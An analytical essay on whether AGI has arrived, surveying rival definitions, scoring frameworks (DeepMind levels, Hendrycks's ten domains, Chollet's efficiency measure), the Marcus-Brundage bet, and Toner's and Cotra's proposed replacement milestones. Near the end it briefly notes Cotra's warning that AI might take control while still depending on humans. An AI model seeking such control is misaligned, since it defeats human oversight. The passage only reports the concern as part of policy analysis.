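An older argument for the same conclusion doesn't require models to perform like experts. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that models such as ChatGPT invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but argued that they had the kind of ability that counts as general intelligence, whatever its level. Earlier systems did only what engineers had planned for them. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments.

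By contrast, they argued, language models are general in the topics they cover, the tasks they attempt, the media they can process, the languages they use, and their "instructability". Instructability is the most important of these to their argument. A user can describe a new task, or show a few examples of it, and the model will try it with no further training, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. The essay's example is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Because designers don't have to anticipate each task, a model can attempt anything a person can describe.

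Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word of any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser notes that human minds work differently, since people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay compares these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far exceed it in speed, memory and reliability. But generality has an exact meaning for computers that it lacks for minds. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, responding at Daily Nous to the Nature article, doubted that Turing would have extended this idea to intelligence. Agüera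 y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that general intelligence is continuous and that we should measure it on many scales. Their only sharp distinction is between systems that do tasks their designers foresaw and systems that accept new ones. Accepting new tasks was an important advance, but a system can accept a task and still do it badly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, focused on this gap. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused the essay of lowering the bar for AGI. Models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training text must have explained both. When the two asked Shane Legg, he agreed diplomatically that his Google colleagues had set a lower standard. Marcus and Davis also observed that scientists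 built the World Wide Web for sharing papers and it turned out to be useful for shopping, yet nobody calls it AGI. The comparison is weak, because people had to build each new use of the Web, while a model will try a new task as soon as someone describes it. Their complaint about reliability was much stronger in 2023. Later models have made many of their examples obsolete, including five-digit multiplication, which is partly why Chen and colleagues could argue for depth as well as breadth.

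### What the critics of the Nature article reject

Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of a reply they published in Nature. They argue that high benchmark scores don't show general ability. Developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or closely similar material, so a model may do well on the test but badly in slightly different conditions. They cite medical models that became unstable after minor changes and stayed accurate when researchers removed key inputs, which suggests that the models hadn't been using those inputs.

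Some of their other evidence is less persuasive. They quote an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity growth depends on how widely firms use AI as well as on what it can do, and the estimate predates the models Chen and colleagues had in mind. They also say that AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombine known techniques. That was fair in early 2026, but it doesn't fit the much harder mathematics AI produced later that year.

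The best evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed on the ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgment, while models tended to answer confidently anyway. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour can come from different processes, so behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and they discovered it by giving models a task and looking at the answers. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that models have enough depth, but not a reason to stop judging them by what they do.

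Chen and colleagues respond to complaints about confident error by noting that humans also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. This only partly answers the complaints. One commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer might be weak. The commenter bet that those doubts would match the professor's actual mistakes, and thought that a language model's mistakes were completely unpredictable by comparison.

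*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general defence of the models, though it is about whether language models have any mental states, not about AGI. (Two of its four authors work in the Google team that Agüera y Arcas founded.) They argue that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. For example, models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because the software splits a word into chunks before the model receives it, so the error was more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This is a good defence when failures are isolated, but it doesn't help much if a model is overconfident across a whole class of judgments.

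In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) instead rejects the inference from people to machines, saying that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat humans and language models as comparable black boxes. In his view, nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, so there is no competing explanation to intelligence. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens (words or pieces of words), which Vannacci considers enough to explain what the models do. To establish AGI, he argues, one would have to find cognitive behaviour that this mechanism could not fully account for.

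Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, yet it's hard to see how any machine could pass this test, because everything a computer does, however capable it is, follows from its mechanism. Humans might fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained all our behaviour in terms of neurons. A model may both predict tokens and reason, since these could be descriptions of one process at different levels of detail. Knowing what a model's training rewarded doesn't explain how it found a particular proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

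The philosopher Tim Maudlin posted a better version of the objection on both philosophy blogs. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is normally enough to tell that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit. Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment about a giant look-up table with a stored reply for every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

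The look-up table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues can accept that, because inference to the best explanation never guarantees its conclusion, and a table larger than the visible universe isn't a serious explanation of how any system on the market works. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output at a practical size, but this assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The fake fruit objection is harder to dismiss. If a company has trained a system to sound like a person, sounding like one is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be from a stranger on the phone.

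Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also argues that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a serious problem for the Turing test and for conversational tests in general. It matters much less for work that someone can check independently. Salvaggio concedes this about programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can.

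### How much of the dispute is about the definition

A shared definition of AGI would settle only some of these disagreements. If AGI meant doing a broad range of text-based tasks about as well as an ordinary person, Marcus and his co-authors might still say that models aren't reliable enough. Better tests could settle that question, and the performance of newer models has partly supported Chen's view. If the definition also required independent goals, efficient learning and physical skill, Chen and colleagues would have to agree that AGI hadn't arrived, since they already accept that models fall short on these. Neither definition would satisfy Maudlin and Vannacci, who doubt that output alone can show that a machine is intelligent.

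Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the definition isn't open to choice in this way, because AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and Chen and colleagues have weakened that standard. This account of the original meaning is right for Legg, Hutter and Goertzel, but Gubrud's paper and the opening page of the 2007 book used the term differently, so there was no single standard to weaken.

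The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, although "AGI" makes people think of C-3PO and Commander Data. It also says that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", and that the answer to the question in the Nature article's title is therefore yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a reason to expect such mixed answers. They think AI's capabilities are likely to stay uneven, which makes a single scale of intelligence misleading.

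*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that its claim depends on where the threshold is set. In 2018, its author would have expected AGI to think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. The post judges that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three criteria and arguably the fourth, though making a peanut butter sandwich is an awkward case, and calls the result "minimum viable AGI". It grants that people often use AGI to mean "the whole thing", including continuous learning and a robot body, and that these models are not that. One reader compared the question to asking exactly when a group of hikers has walked into a cloud. Another objected that the term exists only as a contrast to narrow AI, so a system that still can't do some of what people do at a computer is narrow.

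## The case that AGI is a real target not yet reached

Chen and colleagues thought any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, so they argued from clear cases. Other researchers admit that a threshold involves some arbitrary choices but want to write one down anyway, so that anyone can test a system against it and see what is missing. They include Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that language models aren't AGI. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang specified no definition, test or standard of evidence when they spoke of AGI's arrival, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

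### DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. It judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so the system needn't be conscious or think like a person. An ability counts once someone has demonstrated it, even if law or cost keeps the system out of use. Physical skills are optional, but a system must have what the paper calls metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

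They then placed AI systems on a grid, with breadth (narrow or general) on one axis and performance compared with people on the other.

| Level | Passing mark | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
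| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Above the lowest level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's percentile on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT was already Competent at simple coding and short essays, but it was only Emerging overall because it did worse at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

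The grid removes part of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that it was already here in 2023, and Morris and colleagues agree if that means Emerging AGI. OpenAI's Charter describes something closer to Virtuoso AGI. Morris and colleagues think most other definitions correspond to Competent AGI, which no public system had reached when they wrote.

They put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make the higher levels practical, but people still choose the level. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and use it only to summarise notes when a doctor asks. OpenAI's Charter combines capability and autonomy by making "highly autonomous" part of its definition of AGI. Separating them helps in judging risk, because the same model can be fairly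 safe as a consultant and dangerous when it acts alone.

The grid's main weakness is that nobody can use it to grade a system. Morris and colleagues did not specify a set of tasks, and they only guessed that the share a system must pass would be very high but below 100%. They noted that it is easier to show that a system falls short, since this only requires finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Without a test, even careful readers disagree about what the grid implies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues considered the systems of 2023 competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level, although they had classed those systems as Emerging AGI.

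This scheme also measures breadth more crudely than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme classes systems only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed several levels of generality instead.

### From tasks to faculties

DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the unspecified tasks with ten mental faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both frameworks, so the changes partly revise their own earlier ideas.

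Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats for each faculty. The sample would represent adults who have finished secondary school, rather than skilled adults. This makes the comparison easier for the system in specialised areas, because its answers to legal questions would be compared with the public's rather than lawyers'. But weaknesses are harder to hide, because the result is ten separate scores rather than a single verdict about "most" tasks.

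Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles but don't label any of them AGI. A system with the first profile is below the human median on at least one of ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real work. The second profile is above the median on all ten, and the third is at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even a system with the third profile would need "further scrutiny", since no sample captures everything people can do.

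Beating the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds, and a machine that did it would be more evenly capable than most people. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

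This framework's main weakness is that many of its tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, to get outsiders to build the missing tests.

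They also haven't settled how to treat a system's tools. They want to test the whole system, including its harness (the software around the model that determines its tools and memory), because that is what people use. But a system that can search the internet may score highly on a test of historical memory without remembering anything. Giving the human volunteers the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still wouldn't measure memory.

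### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and included scores for real systems. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, recruited more than 30 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, Eric Schmidt and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's.

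To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that most modern intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists built it by giving many different tests to many people and grouping the tests that the same people tended to do well on. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest, each worth 10% of the total. They set the passing mark at 100%, which is stricter than "well-educated" suggests because it requires mastery of every domain, not just the equivalent of a college degree.

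GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing and speech. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knew, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. A typical storage task is to recall what the user and a colleague discussed yesterday, or to format a document by a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

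In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. So the 57% is the score of a model from the summer of 2025, and it is weak evidence of how close the models of late 2026 are to the passing mark. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition, they expected no system to reach 100% within a year.

The total also depends on how one combines the ten domain scores. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) is 90%, because strength in some domains can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, treats every domain as essential and gives 0, because one zero makes the product zero.

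Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that adding is the wrong choice, because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs somewhere to keep what one has learned. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both kinds:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the *s* are the scores in *n* domains, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more, when *p* is −1. Fourati's score averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the published table gives 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

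These stricter averages have problems of their own. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which should be zero given its score for memory storage. It isn't zero only because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from collapsing. How much that matters is clear from what happens when nine domains stay at 100% and the tenth improves:

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
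|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

A system that remembered one thing in a hundred would be almost as forgetful as one that remembered nothing, but its geometric mean would be 63% instead of 0. No formula can determine how much memory is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a minimum for each family of abilities, which a system must meet even on its worst set of tests. That seems a better way to define a passing mark, although somebody still has to choose the minimums.

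The weights are also a choice. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights give a system nine points for scoring 90% on processing speed, even if it can't retain anything new. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of the total to sensory and motor ability, so a system that can't sense or move would get at most 50%.

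Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. The weights don't affect the threshold for AGI, because a system with 100% in every domain scores 100% under any weights and any of these averages. They change only how far away AGI appears to be. That is a good reason not to read GPT-5's 57% as more than halfway to AGI, particularly as 10 of its 43 missing points were for an ability it lacked completely. The choice of abilities matters more, because adding one, such as motor skill, does change what a system must do to reach AGI.

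### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet would object that most such tests measure skill and not how efficiently a system acquires it. His 2019 paper turns that efficiency into a formula. Without its weights and its allowance for different courses of training, it comes down to this:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

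A task counts toward the score once the system has reached a set level of skill at it. Unfamiliar tasks raise the score, while built-in knowledge and practice lower it.

Suppose a lab trains a model on a million puzzles that resemble the ones in a test. The model will solve more of the test, but it has also had more experience, and the puzzles are now less difficult for it because they are familiar. Both changes lower its intelligence by Chollet's measure. Building the solutions in by hand would have the same effect, so in principle the usual ways of gaming a test lower a model's measured intelligence.

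In practice nobody can calculate the formula's value because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Outsiders also rarely know what a lab trained its model on. The formula gives a scale but no passing mark, so one has to add a comparison with people.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. The latest version measures both whether a system finishes an unfamiliar game and how many actions it takes to learn it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that current frontier models are generally about as efficient as people once they have understood the rules. But the action count covers only practice during the test, not the earlier training that gives a language model nearly all its experience. A good result therefore shows that a system can learn quickly after extensive training.

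### A bet on ten tasks

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

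They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults: following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, understanding a new novel, writing short obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. They class two as expert work, namely writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The last four, which they describe as close to the limit of what the best people can do, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

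The conditions show how much a usable test has to specify. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. The conditions allow some tailoring for each task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. An agreed panel of judges has broad discretion and may take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They also had to soften the mathematical task after Daniel Litt raised concerns about its setup.

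Only six tasks are outside the hardest group, so a system needs at least two from within it to pass. Hardly any human could do even one of those. One reader commented that three of them were verging on superintelligence and that the terms favored Marcus. Passing would be strong evidence of AGI, but failing would show little, since a system could do everything an ordinary adult can do at a desk and still write unremarkable screenplays. Morris and colleagues had the opposite worry about an earlier list of Marcus's, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They thought that failing might show a system wasn't AGI, but that passing five tasks might not show that it was.

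### What a target is good for

The best argument for keeping AGI as a goal is that a list of human abilities exposes gaps that commercial success can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of what they call "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it starts work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Both methods are useful, but looking up documents isn't the same as learning from recent experience. Rereading also takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it won't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience.

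Anyone who judged such a system only by its sales or the number of tasks it completed might not notice the gap in memory storage. A list of faculties makes the gap obvious. Closing it is a research problem, for which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model as it works. Fourati's calculations also show that the gap matters. When he raised GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 30% and left its other scores unchanged, its overall score rose substantially. Altman, who has no obvious interest in making his products look limited, still saw the gap in GPT-5.6.

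It is less clear that the target leads anyone to do this research. Hendrycks and colleagues link their domains to existing work, such as Chollet's puzzles, Meta's attempts to model the physical world and the startup World Labs' work on space and navigation. Those projects began before the definition existed, and labs have commercial reasons to want models that remember their customers. The frameworks may be more useful for finding neglected abilities, such as metacognition, that are less profitable and have few good tests, according to Burnell and colleagues.

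Limiting the definition to human-level thinking also keeps AGI separate from other things people fear or hope for. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AIs that could create a pandemic, attack power grids, do all AI research by themselves, or make human labour obsolete, and they note that some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it. They reject profit as a test, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. On this view, AGI doesn't have to be the warning sign for every danger, and a government would be mistaken to wait for it before preparing for an AI-designed virus.

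### Do human tests fit machines?

Psychologists identified the abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by seeing which test scores correlate in people, and those scores may not correlate in machines. A person who can hold a list of words in mind can usually do something similar with sounds. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, a quarter of the marks with images, and none with sound. Working memory may therefore not be a single ability in such a system. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests are valid for computers before using them.

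Some items matter less for a machine than for a person. GPT-5 lost points on speed partly because it was slow to react and to move a mouse pointer, although it reads and writes quickly. Stephen Hawking would have lost points on the same items, and somebody born deaf would lose at least the ten points for hearing, but nobody would say that either lacked general intelligence. So general intelligence in people can't require a score of 100%, and it's hard to see why it should in machines. Burnell and colleagues are more flexible, and note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

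Defenders of the frameworks can reply that psychology supplies a checklist, not a theory of how machines work. A system that can't remember yesterday's meeting will be worse at many jobs, whatever the reason it forgets. This reply is good for memory, learning and planning, which most kinds of work require, but weaker for reaction time or musical rhythm. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real jobs, and that AI systems have abilities a human checklist leaves out, such as sensing with lasers.

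Companies can also train for any published target. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material close to the test. To counter this, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and have evaluators reword questions to see whether the score holds. They accept that two graders can then reach different totals for the same model, although an operational definition is supposed to prevent such disagreement. Marcus and Brundage face the same trade-off, and their solution depends on both sides trusting the judges.

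Aguilera Briones argues that a company can't drop the abilities its model is bad at without everyone noticing, because psychologists drew up the list before the dispute about AI began. But Aguilera Briones adds that the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines were later choices, and that the definition doesn't specify whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when prompted. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, one specialist quoted by Information Age went further and said that no definition or measure was yet stable enough to judge whether the model was AGI.

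Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. That would make it much harder to game, but the same system could pass in March and fail in June. The company that built it would complain, with some justification, that the standard had changed.

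## The case for dropping the word

The scoring frameworks try to save the term AGI by making it precise, but Helen Toner would rather drop it. She thinks it was useful for years and stopped being useful because AI got better. She doesn't argue that AI is overhyped or that general machines are impossible.

### The fuzzy cloud

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single centre. She doesn't object to fuzziness itself, since people can talk about love, justice and freedom, which are also fuzzy. A vague word is useful if listeners understand roughly which direction the speaker is pointing in. When the best AI systems read handwritten postcodes or filtered spam, every idea in the cloud was far away in the same direction, so people could say "AGI" and be understood.

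Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the term no longer identifies a particular kind of system. Toner imagines three people who think they mean the same thing by "AGI". One means o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025) with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. If they debated whether AGI causes mass unemployment, the first could look up last year's figures, while the second would be guessing about a world nobody has seen.

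Toner thinks the trouble began as early as November 2022. The original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways, but it was general in a way no earlier kind of AI had been. People could have retired the term AGI then, but instead they coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which she sarcastically calls "obviously a totally different thing".

Toner finds that people use "AGI" for two purposes, and she suggests a replacement for each. Some use it to predict a phase change, after which things will be different from how they are now. Toner asks them to name the milestone they think will cause the change and explain why it would. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should talk about fully automated AI research. Someone who expects massive and permanent job losses should talk about AI as adaptable as people. Someone who fears that AI could wipe out humanity should talk about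 AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips. Her list also includes AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which would change how we ought to treat it.

Other people use "AGI" to mean that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests they say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or, in one word, "superintelligence". That term is vague too, but superintelligence is still distant enough for it to be useful, as AGI was twenty years ago. People who expect a radically different world could instead describe it, for example by predicting that civilisation's energy output will grow tenfold every year. She prefers such signs to economic statistics because some of the people who have thought most about the subject expect huge changes that the statistics might not show.

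Her advice about phase changes seems right. A government preparing for job losses needs a different plan from one preparing for an intelligence explosion, and neither can work out what to do from a forecast of "AGI by 2030". It is less clear that following her advice requires dropping the word. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the term AGI and still defined several dangerous kinds of AI separately. Someone who drops it can be just as vague about "transformative AI". The word also still distinguishes a company like OpenAI from one that only wants to make a better image generator.

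### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area. Nobody in New York needs to ask what "drive to the Bay Area" means, but near the end of the trip the passengers may well argue about whether Santa Cruz counts, even though San Francisco clearly does. Whether one has arrived becomes more ambiguous near any real region, so a growing dispute doesn't show that the destination was incoherent.

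This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the quarrels of 2025 and 2026 that AGI never meant anything. It doesn't prove that AGI is a coherent idea, because people approaching an incoherent goal would quarrel too, so the quarrels are poor evidence either way.

Toner's argument mostly holds even if Irving's comparison of AGI to the Bay Area is right, since she is asking whether the word still helps people understand each other. A driver who has reached the edge of the Bay Area needs a street address, but that doesn't mean the region is imaginary. Toner and Irving come closest to disagreeing about her prediction that in ten years it will seem misguided to have asked when we would reach AGI, because AGI "was always a fuzzy cloud - not a specific milestone". But a region isn't a specific milestone either, so Irving's comparison is compatible even with that prediction.

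The comparison may break down because the Bay Area is small. Someone at its edge can drive to any other part in a few hours, but a system at the edge of AGI could be many years from the far side because AI's capabilities are jagged. If developers soon give models lasting memory and physical skill, the definitions will turn out to have been close together, and "we are nearly at AGI" will have been reasonable to say. If those gaps take another fifteen years to close, the sentence will have misled many people, and Toner's case for retiring the word early will look much stronger.

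### Are the replacements any clearer?

A new term is an improvement only if people can agree more easily on what would count as reaching it.

"Powerful AI", Dario Amodei's preferred term, combines several requirements, some of which are easy to check. Anyone with access to the data centres could count the running copies of a model. An evaluator could also give a model a long job and see whether it finishes without help. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, already measures the length of task, in human working time, that agents complete half of the time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives METR's latest estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The requirement that a model be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields" is harder to check. An evaluator could give laureates and a model the same unsolved problems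 and have other experts judge the answers blind, but someone would still have to choose the fields, and "most" is as imprecise here as in OpenAI's Charter.

Superintelligence is harder to test. Nobody is going to assemble the huge number of experts needed to test a machine against the standard of Genewein and colleagues. In a policy document that gentic.news quotes, OpenAI instead defines superintelligence much as Altman had, as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Whether a system qualifies depends on which AI the humans have. If they can use the same system, they can always hand in its answer unchanged, so it outperforms them only when their own contributions make the answer worse. A lab could test for this by giving the same problems to the system alone and to experts who use it. But the result would cover only those problems, and the lab would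 still have to decide how many kinds of problem are enough, which has always been a difficulty with AGI too.

Toner wants to use "superintelligence" only to point to something far off, so the term doesn't need a test for whether AI has reached it. One of her readers, who had already seen misleading definitions of it, doubted that it would stay useful even for that. Her own argument suggests that the term will stop being useful once AI gets close, and AI companies already call their next goal superintelligence.

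"Fully automated AI research" has a clear meaning in principle, which is that progress would continue at the same speed if all the human researchers stopped working. No company will run that experiment, so outsiders have to rely on partial measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

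The share of work that AI does can be misleading about how close full automation is. Suppose AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed. Research would go ten times as fast. At 99% it would go a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people would no longer limit its speed. The last few percent therefore matter more than the rest, and they probably include the tasks that are hardest to measure, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

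Even inspectors with inside access find this difficult. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but a company can also speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The milestone is clearer than AGI, but the people best placed to see it have commercial reasons to hide the evidence.

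People often use "recursive self-improvement" for the same thing, but it describes a process in which AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. In a loose sense this has started, since Anthropic says AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. In the strong sense, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. One sign would be equal gains arriving after twelve months, then six, then three, with no increase in staff or computing power. Companies keep adding both, so it would be hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI. The term is already becoming ambiguous in the way AGI is, because one person can say that recursive self-improvement is here and another that it is years away without disagreeing about any fact.

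Ajeya Cotra of METR offers the most concrete replacement. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down" and that she tries to avoid it. She proposes a "self-sufficient AI population" instead, meaning a collection of AI systems, chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make it into wafers and chips, and construct buildings to hold them. Later they would need new science, as the easy sources of energy and materials ran out.

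Nobody can run a test for a self-sufficient AI population, but inspectors could follow the supply chain and list every job that a person still does. The list would depend both on what AI can do and on whether companies have put it to work. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who thinks it will take decades has a real disagreement with her about the future. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She bets that many people who say AGI is already here would find that crazy. This disagreement was hard to see when both sides were talking about AGI, and her milestone makes it clear.

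Yet even Cotra expects an ambiguous period, as one would from Irving's comparison, in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. The milestone also comes too late to serve as a warning. Cotra advises against waiting for it, since AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work.

Conscious AI is the worst of Toner's suggestions for this purpose. It may matter a great deal morally, but researchers don't agree on any observation that would show a machine is conscious, so consciousness is harder to test for than AGI.

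### A number instead of a word

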